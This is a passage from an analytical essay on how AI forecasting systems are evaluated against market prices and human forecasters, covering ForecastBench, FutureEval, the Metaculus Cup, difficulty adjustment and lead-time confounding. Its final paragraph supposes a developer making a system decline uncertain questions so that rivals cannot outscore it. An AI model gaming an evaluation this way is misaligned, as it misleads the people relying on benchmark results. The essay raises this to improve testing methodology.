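Yang and colleagues plotted Brier scores against the time left before resolution. Several leading models did better than the market price far in advance, but the price improved faster and was the most accurate close to resolution. Averaged over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the price 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006, so a reader who saw only these averages could wrongly conclude that the two were about equally accurate at every lead time.

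In Prophet Arena, unlike in TimeSeek, the models receive the current price along with a shared set of news articles, so their worse late scores relative to the market mean that they used the price badly. They may have been too cautious. On markets that resolved "yes", most models gave lower probabilities than the price, even when the price was close to certainty. But Yang and colleagues plotted only those markets, and any forecast below the price looks too cautious when the answer is "yes".

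The early advantage is less certain than the late deficit because the groups with long lead times include only events that Prophet Arena picked up well before they ended. Sports also made up 76% of all the events, so the crossover may come at a different point for elections or economic policy.

### A ranking that changes with the comparison window

The ranking of the systems can also depend on when the tester compares their forecasts. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search forecast 16 US economic indicators every hour until the official release. Their reference was the Bloomberg consensus rather than a market price. The consensus is the median forecast from a survey of professional economists, who can revise their forecasts until shortly before the release.

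The LiveMacro score gives more weight to indicators that move the stock market. Zhao and colleagues use past data to estimate how share prices react when an indicator differs from the consensus. They convert each model's disagreement with the consensus into a predicted reaction and compare it with the actual reaction. A model that scores zero does as well as the consensus, and one with a positive score does better. The main results use each model's last forecast and the final consensus. A second version uses the median of each model's forecasts on the day before the release and the consensus at the end of that day.

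| Forecaster | Last forecast | Day before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −0.017 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −0.132 |
| Statistical model (ARIMA) | −0.118 | −0.118 |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −0.168 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B swap places at the top, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes more, falling from clearly above the statistical model to slightly below it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its last forecast reflected late information. However, the second version also replaces a single forecast with a median, so the change in timing may not be the only cause.

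In another check, they scored each model's five most recent forecasts against the final consensus. Some of these forecasts were made up to six hours before the release, while the consensus can include forecasts that economists submitted in the last hour or two. GPT-5's average score fell to −0.010 and Claude's to −0.101. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the consensus having later information, so a few hours can evidently matter when a model and its reference are almost equally accurate.

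### Whether systems should see the price

A system that repeats the price will score as well as the market without doing any forecasting. Testers can prevent this by withholding the price and blocking the market's website. But on questions with an active market, the system is then tested under conditions no user would choose, because anyone who wanted a good forecast would let it see a price that is free and accurate.

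However, many users ask questions that no market covers, and for them the realistic test is one without the price. *AIA Forecaster* warns that access to prices can mask differences in ability that matter on such questions. Its evidence for this is mixed. On 76 ForecastBench market questions, search improved the Brier score by nearly the same amount without the price (from 0.116 to 0.085) as with it (from 0.103 to 0.075).

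*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tests an agent called BLF, which searches step by step and updates a probability and a written summary of the evidence after each step. Without the price, BLF was 9.3 Brier Index points ahead of the same language model answering in one step without search or tools. When both had the price, along with base rates for the non-market questions, BLF's lead on market questions was 6.2 points.

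On ForecastBench, access to the market price affects scores more than most differences between systems do, so a ranking that mixes systems with and without the price would mostly reflect which ones had it. The organizers run their own baseline models on the same questions both ways. According to Dominus, the median Brier Index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%.

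Dominus also worked out what a system would score by copying the price in the prompt. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the due-date price from the forecaster's squared error. It averages the results, adds back the due-date price's average Brier score across all resolved market questions (0.0769 on 11 August 2026), and converts the total to the Brier Index. The price in the prompt is ten days older and has a Brier score that is 0.0076 worse, so copying it gives

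100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.93.

The baseline models would therefore have done better, on average, by repeating the market price they were given, as would most entries in the competition. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The AI system that came closest, Cassi, had an edge of 0.022 over the market, with a 95% interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403 before that correction.

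The figure of 442 is slightly unfair to the entries because the test compares them with the due-date price, so an entry that copied the older price could have counted as significantly worse. Comparing entries with 70.93, the score for copying the older price, avoids this. On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than that. The threshold applies only to that date because it changes as questions resolve. The score for copying the due-date price, for example, fell from 76.31 in April to 72.26 in August as the pool of questions became harder.

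A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. In one highly ranked entry, 67% of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of a market price. But half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a careful independent forecaster would often arrive at nearly the same number. The tester has to run a system on the same questions with and without the price to find out how much it depends on the price.

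Murphy did this with BLF. The test used 200 market questions from two ForecastBench rounds in October and November 2025.

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| BLF with the price | 85.2 |
| Cassi | 82.0 |
| Price alone | 81.5 |
| GPT-5 with the price, no search | 80.4 |
| BLF without the price | 77.1 |

BLF was the only system that did significantly better than the market price, and it needed the price to do so. Without the price, BLF was 4.4 points behind the market, so it must have found information that was useful in combination with the price but not good enough to replace it.

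The comparison favors BLF because the competing forecasts were live submissions, whereas Murphy ran BLF after the outcomes were known. An audit found leaks in about 1.5% of the material that had passed BLF's filters. When Murphy deliberately let BLF see later information, its score on market questions rose by 14 points, so a few leaks on the right questions could account for some of the lead.

The reference price also appears to be the one that ForecastBench supplies, which would make it ten days old by the forecast date. BLF could search for news up to that date and look up past prices on two of the markets. In Dominus's larger sample, using a price ten days newer improved the Brier score by 0.0076, or 9%. The reference price's score of 81.5 would rise by about one point if its Brier score improved by the same 9%, and by about two points if it improved by the same 0.0076. Part of BLF's 3.7-point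 lead may therefore come from comparing it with an old price. Scoring the price from the forecast date on the same 200 questions would show how much.

### When subtracting the price changes a ranking

It may seem that a leaderboard could deal with copying by ranking systems on their edge over the market. But when all systems answer the same questions at the same time,

average edge = price's average Brier score − system's average Brier score.

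The first term on the right is the same for every system, so edge and Brier score rank systems in the same order. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves this and confirms it on 25 ForecastBench rounds. If the system that copied the price most closely has the best Brier score, it also has the best edge. Pooled skill gives the same order too, because its denominator is the same for every system. Subtracting is still useful because it shows whether a system scored better or worse than the market.

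The systems' ranking can change when they answer different questions or answer at different times. Suppose the market price scores 0.05 on the questions system X answers and 0.15 on the questions system Y answers.

| System | Brier score | Price's Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Y | 0.14 | 0.15 | +0.01 |

X has the better Brier score, but Y has the better edge. The same reversal could occur if X made its forecasts two days before the market closed and Y made its forecasts a month before, with each forecast compared with the market price at the time. Edge is the better measure in both cases because it accounts for how predictable the events were.

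Even so, the allowance is incomplete. On ForecastBench, Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was most uncertain, with a difference of 0.035 between the most and least certain groups of questions. This is larger than the gap between X and Y, so Y's advantage could come from having been given more uncertain questions. In TimeSeek, models likewise do best against early prices and prices near 50%. Systems therefore still need to be compared on the same questions and at the same lead time, even when each forecast is scored against the price at the same moment.

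### What a system adds to the price

Vaticinus Research measures how much information a system adds beyond the market price. It predicts the outcomes from the price alone, then from the price and the system's forecasts together, and records how much the logarithmic score improves. Adding any second predictor improves the fit a little by chance, so it subtracts an estimate of that chance improvement.

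Across 370,972 forecasts by leading language models between 2024 and 2026, the average improvement was about 0.001, meaning that adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. The improvement did not grow as models became more capable. The measure is too noisy to rank individual systems. When Vaticinus Research split the questions into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score.

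Most of these forecasts came from models given only a prompt and, at most, some news articles, so the result provides little evidence about agents that do their own research. Agents submitted by outside teams did somewhat better, though Vaticinus Research considers that evidence fragile.

*AIA Forecaster* describes a system that does its own research, and measures the system's contribution by finding which weighted average of its forecast and the market price has the best Brier score. The two question sets are MarketLiquid, which has 322 actively traded markets with five forecast dates each, and FB-Market, which has the 76 ForecastBench questions.

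| | MarketLiquid | FB-Market |
|---|---|---|
| System's Brier score | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| Price's Brier score | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Weight on system (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.12–0.47) | 0.87 (0.42–1.00) |
| Weight on price | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Combined Brier score | 0.106 | 0.079 |

On MarketLiquid, the system was less accurate than the price, with an edge of −0.015. It still received a third of the weight when the two were combined, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. Judging the system only by its edge would have meant discarding a useful forecast.

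On FB-Market, the system scored 0.075 with the price already in its prompt and 0.085 without it. The low weight of 0.14 therefore shows only that the price added little when it was used a second time. To measure what the system and the price each contribute, the tester should withhold the price while the system makes its forecast and combine the two afterwards. The system's score alone is relevant to questions without a market, and the combined score shows how useful the system is to someone who can see the price.

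## Comparing AI systems with people who forecast at another time

A tester can look up a market price for almost any moment, but forecasts from skilled people are harder to get because someone has to recruit the forecasters, pay them and give them time to work. To compare AI with people, a tester must either collect new human forecasts for each test or reuse earlier ones.

On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute compares current AI systems with superforecasters who answered different questions in 2024, and adjusts statistically for the difference in questions. For FutureEval, the forecasting platform Metaculus pays professional forecasters to answer some of the same open questions as AI bots.

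| | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| People | 39 superforecasters | 10 Pros |
| When they forecast | Once, in July 2024 | In six seasons since 2024, alongside the bots |
| Questions shared with current AI systems | None | About 100 a season |
| Score | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Logarithmic score relative to the other side |

Both comparisons put the best AI roughly level with these people in 2026, but FutureEval's evidence is more direct.

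### How ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty

Half the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (market questions). Software generates the other half from statistics on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices (dataset questions). The overall score is the plain average of a forecaster's scores on the two halves. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore count for as much as their 521 dataset questions.

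A raw Brier score partly reflects how hard the questions were, so Bastani and colleagues subtract an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the due-date price's Brier score. Dataset questions have no price, so the organizers infer difficulty from how well all the forecasters did, using a two-way fixed effects model:

b = a + g + e.

Here b is a forecaster's Brier score on one question, a depends only on the forecaster, g depends only on the question, and e is whatever remains. The model chooses the values of a and g that make the sum of e² as small as possible. Setting the derivatives to zero gives two conditions:

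a = the average of (b − g) over the questions the forecaster answered,

g = the average of (b − a) over the forecasters who answered the question.

Software can start with every g at zero and alternate between the two conditions until the values stop changing. The values would fit the data equally well if 0.01 were added to every g and subtracted from every a, so the tester also has to choose a zero point, for example by making the g values average zero. Each a is then that forecaster's adjusted score, and lower is better.

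Two forecasters who share no questions can be compared only if other forecasters connect them. For example, an old model that answered questions in both 2024 and 2026 could connect people who forecast only in 2024 with an AI system that forecast only in 2026.

| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | – |
| Old model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| New system | – | 0.11 |

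On raw scores, the superforecasters lead the new system by 0.03. But the old model did 0.04 worse in 2026, so the fixed effects model treats the 2026 questions as 0.04 harder. Taking 2024 as the zero point, the new system's adjusted score is 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07, and it leads the superforecasters by 0.01. The same result comes from adding up the differences along the chain:

new system − superforecasters = (0.11 − 0.17) + (0.13 − 0.08) = −0.01.

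Real chains are longer. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues described its standing against them as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty more than a year after the model's training cutoff. A model that forecast in July 2024 can therefore provide a link until July 2025 at the latest, and reaching May 2026 takes at least two intermediate models. If each of the three differences in such a chain has an independent standard error of 0.01, their total has a standard error of 0.017. Using many models at each step reduces this random error, but not any error that all the models share.

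### When the link is misleading

The scores in the example fit several explanations, and the tester can't tell from the scores which one is right.

| What changed between 2024 and 2026 | Superforecasters' score on the 2026 questions | New system's score | Who is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions became 0.04 harder for everyone | 0.12 | 0.11 | New system, by 0.01 |
| Questions became 0.02 harder, and the old model lost another 0.02 as its knowledge aged | 0.10 | 0.11 | People, by 0.01 |
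| Questions became 0.04 harder for AI but only 0.01 harder for people | 0.09 | 0.11 | People, by 0.02 |
| Questions became 0.04 harder for everyone, but the new system forecast later than the old model and gained 0.03 from it | 0.12 | 0.14 at the old model's forecast date | People, by 0.02 |

Aging is probably a modest problem for dataset questions, because the prompt includes a recent value of the statistic. The one-year rule also limits the problem. But if every linking model gets slightly worse with age, the errors are all in the same direction, so they add up along the chain and make later systems look better than they are.

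It is harder to rule out that difficulty differs between people and AI. A single number for difficulty can't suit every forecaster. For example, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so a tester who used them as the link would conclude that every set of questions was equally hard. Models could likewise find a new set of questions harder because it needs more recent news, while people who follow the news barely notice. People might instead find the new set harder than models do if it requires looking up more data. Testers can only find out by having people answer the new questions.

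Leaving out the forecast date is a simpler mistake, which can be fixed by estimating a separate difficulty for each question on each forecast date. Everyone in a ForecastBench round answers at about the same time, so the error in the last row shouldn't occur within a round. Lead times still differ between rounds. The superforecasters' resolved questions have had two years to close. The comparison that the institute published on 16 July 2026 seems to have used an entry labeled 10 May for Cassi, the leading AI system that month. If that entry first forecast on 10 May, its scored questions had lead times of at most 67 days. The adjustment can correct for long-range questions being harder in general, but not for people or AI being relatively better at them.

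The institute tested its method on simulated data. Dominus reports that the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ranking by raw Brier score. This result is a good reason to prefer adjusted scores to raw ones. It is weaker support for a single comparison between two groups that share no questions, because a ranking of many systems can be mostly right even if the human entry is in the wrong place.

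On market questions, the market price replaces the linking model. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the price had 0.1003, so their edge over the market was 0.0173. Cassi's edge on its own questions was 0.0220. Comparing these edges assumes that the market was equally good in both periods. The comparison understates Cassi's relative skill if traders improved between 2024 and 2026, and overstates it if Cassi's questions came from thinner markets.

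Subtracting the market price's score also favors forecasters who are given more of the uncertain questions, because most forecasters do best against the market on those. The effect was smaller among strong forecasters. When Dominus corrected for the superforecasters' mix of questions, their edge changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so this bias is too small to matter here.

### The July 2026 parity claim

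In the first *ForecastBench* paper, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) reported that superforecasters beat the best language model with a p-value below 0.001. Some market questions were still open at that point. According to their conference slides (ForecastBench, 2025), the organizers scored such questions against the crowd's latest forecast, so part of that result measured agreement with the crowd rather than accuracy. In October 2025, the superforecasters' adjusted Brier score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101. In March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues extended the trend and projected parity in March or May 2027, depending on the scale.

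The Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity between AI systems and superforecasters much sooner, in July 2026. Its test assumes that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, then calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in the same direction. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all too high to reject equal accuracy.

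Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the margins of error that Dominus calculates for the market questions show how much the test could miss. Cassi's edge over the market exceeds the superforecasters' by 0.0047, with a standard error of about 0.012. With that standard error, a one-sided test would miss a true gap of 0.02, the size of GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025, about half the time. The market-question data are therefore consistent with a meaningful lead for either side, though the full comparison also includes dataset questions, which are more numerous.

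The institute similarly cautioned that the results are more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than surpassing them, that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that the extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. On market questions, Cassi was the first system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute highlighted this result because such questions often require judgment about one-off events.

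The most persistent critic has been Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the result. In April, it objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the comparison is "extrapolated, not head-to-head", which the institute accepts. It also criticized people who cited the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, as evidence of parity. That criticism was fair then, but the July claim rests on the main leaderboard, which includes market questions.

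Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the July claim, argues that many market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A forecaster can do well on both using records and base rates. This weakens the argument that success on market questions shows skill at the novel geopolitical questions Good Judgment's clients ask, though it doesn't undermine the scores themselves. The company also complains that nobody has established how much the top systems rely on market prices, though the superforecasters saw those prices too.

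Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that AI developers get many attempts. The superforecasters have one entry, while the top AI entry is the best of hundreds. If ten equally good systems had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.009, the top scorer would on average look 0.014 better than it was. Systems that answer the same questions make many of the same errors, so the real effect is smaller, but it could easily account for a lead of 0.0047.

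On the other hand, the human entry is the median of a group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical member's forecast. A reader of Bastani and colleagues complained that this was unfair to a single language model. That complaint has less force now because Cassi also combines several models. Still, a system that matches the superforecasters' median is probably better than most individual superforecasters.

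Comparing published scores from different dates can also mislead. In April 2026, Good Judgment cited a superforecaster score of 80.3 on market questions, measured on the Brier Index, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system. By August, the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' index fell 4.7 points, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the market price's average Brier score, which ForecastBench adds back, rose 37%. Comparing Cassi's August score with the superforecasters' April score would make it look as if people were still ahead.

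The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December. On 19 November, Alexander still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters. The new round could test the adjustment as well as the systems, by showing whether the 2024 scores correctly predict how superforecasters do on 2026 questions. The test will be imperfect if the new group uses AI for research, which top human forecasters already do, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

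### FutureEval and the timing of its forecasts

FutureEval needs no linking model because people and bots answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the season from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Metaculus chose ten Pros for their track records and clear explanations, and they answered a random sample of 99 of those questions.

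Metaculus compares a team of Pros with a team of ten bots. For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus picks the ten bots by their results on the questions the Pros don't answer. A bot can get onto the team through luck on those questions, but that luck doesn't carry over into the comparison with the Pros. This avoids the bias of picking the best of many ForecastBench entries by the same scores used to compare it with the superforecasters.

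The Pros had three days to work on each question, while the bots could forecast only during the last hour and a half. Metaculus scored the forecasts that stood at the close. Both sides had the same deadline, but a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't return could miss up to three days of news. The bots' forecasts were never more than 90 minutes old. The timing was similar at the start of the series in 2024, when people typically had one to three days, according to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*.

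Three days matter much more for a question about next week than for one that closes in three months. But the Pros had longer to think than the bots, and they could read one another's forecasts and comments, while Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. Metaculus could repeat the comparison using only Pros who updated on the last day to find out how much the stale forecasts hurt the Pros' scores.

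### Peer scores at a single moment

Metaculus uses a relative version of the logarithmic score. A forecaster's peer score on a question is 100 times the average of

ln(forecaster's probability ÷ another forecaster's probability)

over all the other forecasters, using the probability each gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and zero is average. If a question resolves "yes" and three forecasters gave it 80%, 60% and 40%, their peer scores are +49, +6 and −55. The scores always add up to zero, so a hard question doesn't lower everyone's score.

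An ordinary peer score is an average over the time a question was open. A spot peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, which in FutureEval is the close. With just two sides, it becomes the head-to-head score:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, on a geometric average. At −1.25, they gave it about 1% less. (For numerical questions, the forecasts are probability densities.)

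Peer scores from different tournaments aren't comparable, because they depend on who else entered. GreeneiBot2, which won in spring, averaged 18.9 against the other bots. The combined forecast of Metaculus users averages 14.8 on the main site, but it is scored against people, so the two figures don't show that the bot was better.

### From −20 to nearly zero

The latest results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A negative score means that the Pros did better.

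| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is estimated from the published p-value of 0.935. Weighting the two 2026 seasons by their precision gives an average of about −1.0, with an interval of −4.1 to 2.1. This is better evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's p-values because it limits how far behind the bots could plausibly be. At the lower end of the interval, the bots gave the actual outcome about 4% less probability than the Pros did.

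The sudden improvement after mid-2025 needs more caution. Metaculus introduced numerical and multiple-choice questions in the first quarter of 2025, as Wilson and Bash explain, so the earliest seasons aren't fully comparable with the later ones. That change can't explain the later rise, because the bots' score on yes-or-no questions alone rose from −14.8 in Q2 2025 to −2.5 in spring 2026.

Easier questions could have contributed. When both teams are nearly certain of the right answer, the ratio of their probabilities is close to one and the score is close to zero, whatever their skill. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the scores across questions fell from about 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026. This pattern would result either from better bots that agreed with the Pros more often or from more predictable questions. Publishing the Pros' average logarithmic score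 for each season would help to separate these explanations.

The average score is a better measure of skill than the share of questions won. In spring, the Pros beat the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, a share that chance alone would rarely produce, even though the average scores were almost equal. A forecaster can win most questions without being more skilled. For example, if many events each have a 90% chance of happening, someone who always says 95% beats someone who always says 90% on nine questions out of ten, but loses by so much on the tenth that their average head-to-head score is −2.

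FutureEval supports the claim that a team of leading bots forecasts about as well as a team of ten Pros on the kind of questions Metaculus asks, but it doesn't support the same claim about an ordinary bot. In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, and the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In summer, only four Pros beat every bot. Combining bots helps only up to a point, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

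These averages also don't show whether the two sides perform equally well at every lead time. The spring questions resolved between January and May, so lead times varied widely. Splitting the 99 questions into three equal groups would raise the standard error from 1.8 points to about 3.2 in each group, so Metaculus would need several seasons' results to draw a useful curve of skill against lead time.

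### The Metaculus Cup and the value of updating

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about 50 to 60 questions. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report that put a bot from the startup Mantic eighth out of 549 in the summer 2025 Cup, the first time a bot had made the top ten. Another company's bot, Preseen, finished third in spring 2026. On 20 August 2026, while the summer Cup was still running, the bot laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville, who works with Preseen. He compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove AI equals human forecasters.

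Bots in FutureEval have 90 minutes to answer a question, but entrants in the Cup can keep updating their forecasts while a question is open. An ordinary peer score averages over that whole period, so it rewards entrants for being right early and reacting quickly to news.

Suppose two forecasters with equally good judgment both give a question 50% when it opens. On day 10, news comes out that makes 80% the correct probability. The bot changes its forecast at once, and the person does so on day 20. The question closes on day 30. If the answer is "yes", the bot's time-averaged head-to-head score is

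100 × ln(0.80 ÷ 0.50) × 10/30 = 15.7.

If the answer is "no", it is −30.5. Since "yes" has an 80% chance, the bot's expected score is

(0.8 × 15.7) − (0.2 × 30.5) = 6.4.

A spot score on day 5 or day 25 would have been zero. The ten-day delay alone changes the score by more than the gap between the Pros and the bots in spring 2026.

Starting early also helps a forecaster's score. If days without a forecast count as zero, someone who would beat the field by 10 points every day scores 10 by joining at the opening and 5 by joining halfway through. Metaculus ranks entrants by the sum of their scores, so the same forecaster would also double their total by answering twice as many questions.

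Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* shows how much participation affects a ranking. A Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%. It also came 37th among the 51 entrants who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom third of that group. Everyone who beat it was in the group, while most of the entrants it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions.

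Quick updates are useful to people who rely on a forecast from day to day, so it's reasonable for the Cup to reward them. Bots can provide them with little human effort. De Neufville describes Preseen's agent monitoring Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans, and says that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. A high place in the Cup is therefore evidence that a bot provides a good forecasting service, including keeping its forecasts up to date. It is weaker evidence that the bot would beat a person who forecast at the same time.

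The Cup is also small. In the August standings, laertes had 661 points, and the first- and fifth-placed entrants were 128 points apart. In the spring FutureEval season, a leading bot's scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 37 points. If scores in the Cup vary as much, a total over fifty independent questions has a standard error of about 260 points, so the order of the top five is mostly luck. Ben Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons of bots and people, warned after the 2025 result that most of the contestants were amateurs.

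Metaculus could compare bots and people more fairly using the same tournament by rescoring forecasts at a few fixed times, such as 30, seven and one days before the scheduled close, and counting only forecasts that entrants made or confirmed in the previous 24 hours. This would exclude many people's forecasts, so Metaculus would need to combine several Cups and compare each bot only with the remaining people on the same questions.

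## From raw forecasts to a published comparison, with a worked example

Suppose a tester backtests two AI systems with web search, X and Y, and collects 100 forecasts from each. The systems and all their scores are invented. X answered most of its questions in the last week before the scheduled close, while Y answered most of them more than a month ahead. The tester sorts the forecasts into three lead-time groups and averages the Brier scores.

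| Lead time | X's forecasts | X's Brier score | Y's forecasts | Y's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 days | 60 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 8–30 days | 30 | 0.150 | 30 | 0.140 |
| 31–90 days | 10 | 0.210 | 60 | 0.190 |
| All forecasts | 100 | 0.120 | 100 | 0.1645 |

X leads by 0.0445 on the raw average, but Y scores better in every group. If Y had kept its group scores but had X's mix of lead times, it would have averaged 0.112 and led X by 0.008. Y's actual mix of lead times worsens its average by 0.0525, which puts X ahead.

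Collecting more data doesn't fix this. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, X's raw lead is about 1.6 standard errors. With ten times as many forecasts and the same averages, the lead would be about five standard errors, and a tester who looked only at statistical significance would be sure X was better.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Harbord (2015), in *Spurious skill?*, gives an example from weather forecasting and warns that pooling can change the sign of a skill measure as well as its size. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, show that pooling can make forecasts look skillful when they aren't. They imagine two islands where nobody can forecast the weather better than by using its usual frequencies. If an event happens on 90% of days on one island and 10% on the other, a forecaster who knows only those two numbers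 has a Brier score of 0.09. If the tester's reference forecast is the combined frequency of 50%, which scores 0.25, the forecaster appears to have a skill of 0.64. Hamill and Juras prefer to analyze each group separately, which for a tester of AI systems means also calculating any base rate within each lead-time group.

### Reweighting to a common mix of lead times

If the tester needs a single number, the solution is to give each lead-time group a fixed weight and use the same weights for both systems:

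adjusted score = Σ (group's weight × system's average score in the group).

| Weights for the three groups | X | Y | Y's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.150 | 0.138 | 0.012 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (X's mix) | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.008 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% (Y's mix) | 0.180 | 0.1645 | 0.0155 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.020 |

Y leads under any weights because it leads in every group. The choice of weights often matters more than it does here. For example, if Y had scored 0.100 in the shortest group, it would still lead by 0.007 under equal weights, but X would lead by 0.001 under the 60–30–10 mix.

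Health statisticians use the same method to compare death rates in places with older and younger populations. Their choice of a standard population is arbitrary, and IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, cautions that the adjusted rates are comparable only if they use the same standard. Likewise, scores from two forecasting leaderboards are comparable only if both use the same weights.

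The organizer should choose the weights before seeing any scores, based on what the ranking is for. The Developmental Testbed Center's *GO Index Description* lists such weights for a weather index, in which forecasts of each variable 12, 24, 36 and 48 hours ahead count in the ratio 4:3:2:1. The UK's Met Office combines skill scores for one to five days ahead using weights that reflect its agreed mission. If a forecasting benchmark isn't designed for a particular user, equal weights are reasonable as long as the organizer also publishes the group scores. A grantmaker who needs forecasts two months ahead can then ignore the first two groups.

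The rules should be fixed early because, as Metaculus points out, once the results are in, someone can usually find a scoring method that supports the outcome they prefer. Like the weights, the boundaries between groups need to be fixed early, since moving a boundary from 30 days to 35 could change which system leads in a group.

Testers who also report calibration should calculate it within each group. Merkle and Hartman (2018) point out in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* that the usual formulas for splitting a Brier score into calibration and other parts don't readily apply to forecasts with unequal weights and different time horizons.

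### Keeping only questions both systems answered on the same date

Reweighting corrects for the mix of groups but not for differences within them. The 31–90-day group is wide, so X's ten forecasts could have an average lead time of 40 days while Y's 60 forecasts average 80 days. The questions could also differ. In the shortest group, X answered 60 questions and Y answered ten. If X scored 0.070 on the ten that Y also answered, it forecast those questions better than Y did, even though its average for the whole group is worse.

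The tester can avoid both problems by keeping only the questions that both systems answered on the same forecast date. In the example, that leaves at most 50 pairs, with 10, 30 and 10 in the three groups. Suppose all 50 remain and the group averages stay the same. Y then still leads by 0.012 when the groups are weighted equally.

Rankings can change a lot when the set of questions changes. In September 2024, partway through Metaculus's first bot tournament, a bot called mf-bot-3 ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with its professional forecasters on shared questions. One reason was a question on whether "Rockstar" would win a music award. The bot gave this a 1% chance and lost 383 points when it happened, but the professionals hadn't answered that question, so it counted only in the first ranking. Metaculus attributes the differences between the two rankings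 mostly to noise. The comparison on shared questions was the fair one, but it used far fewer questions, so luck could easily sway it.

If two systems have answered too few of the same questions, the tester can adjust for question difficulty, as Bastani and colleagues do for ForecastBench, but the result then depends on the adjustment's assumptions. Running the missing forecasts is usually easier. In a backtest with a frozen archive, X can still answer the 50 long-range questions that only Y has answered.

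### Missing forecasts and empty groups

Systems sometimes crash, refuse to answer or return text that the software can't read as a probability. Li, Li and Cong got usable answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on only 1,152 of 1,502 recent questions. Because failures aren't random, they compared two models only on the questions both had answered. Filling the gaps with zero, the model's own average forecast or 50% would have biased the comparison, each in a different way.

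Dropping the unanswered questions lets a system influence which questions count. A developer could make a system decline whenever it was unsure, and rival systems would then be unable to outscore it on those questions.

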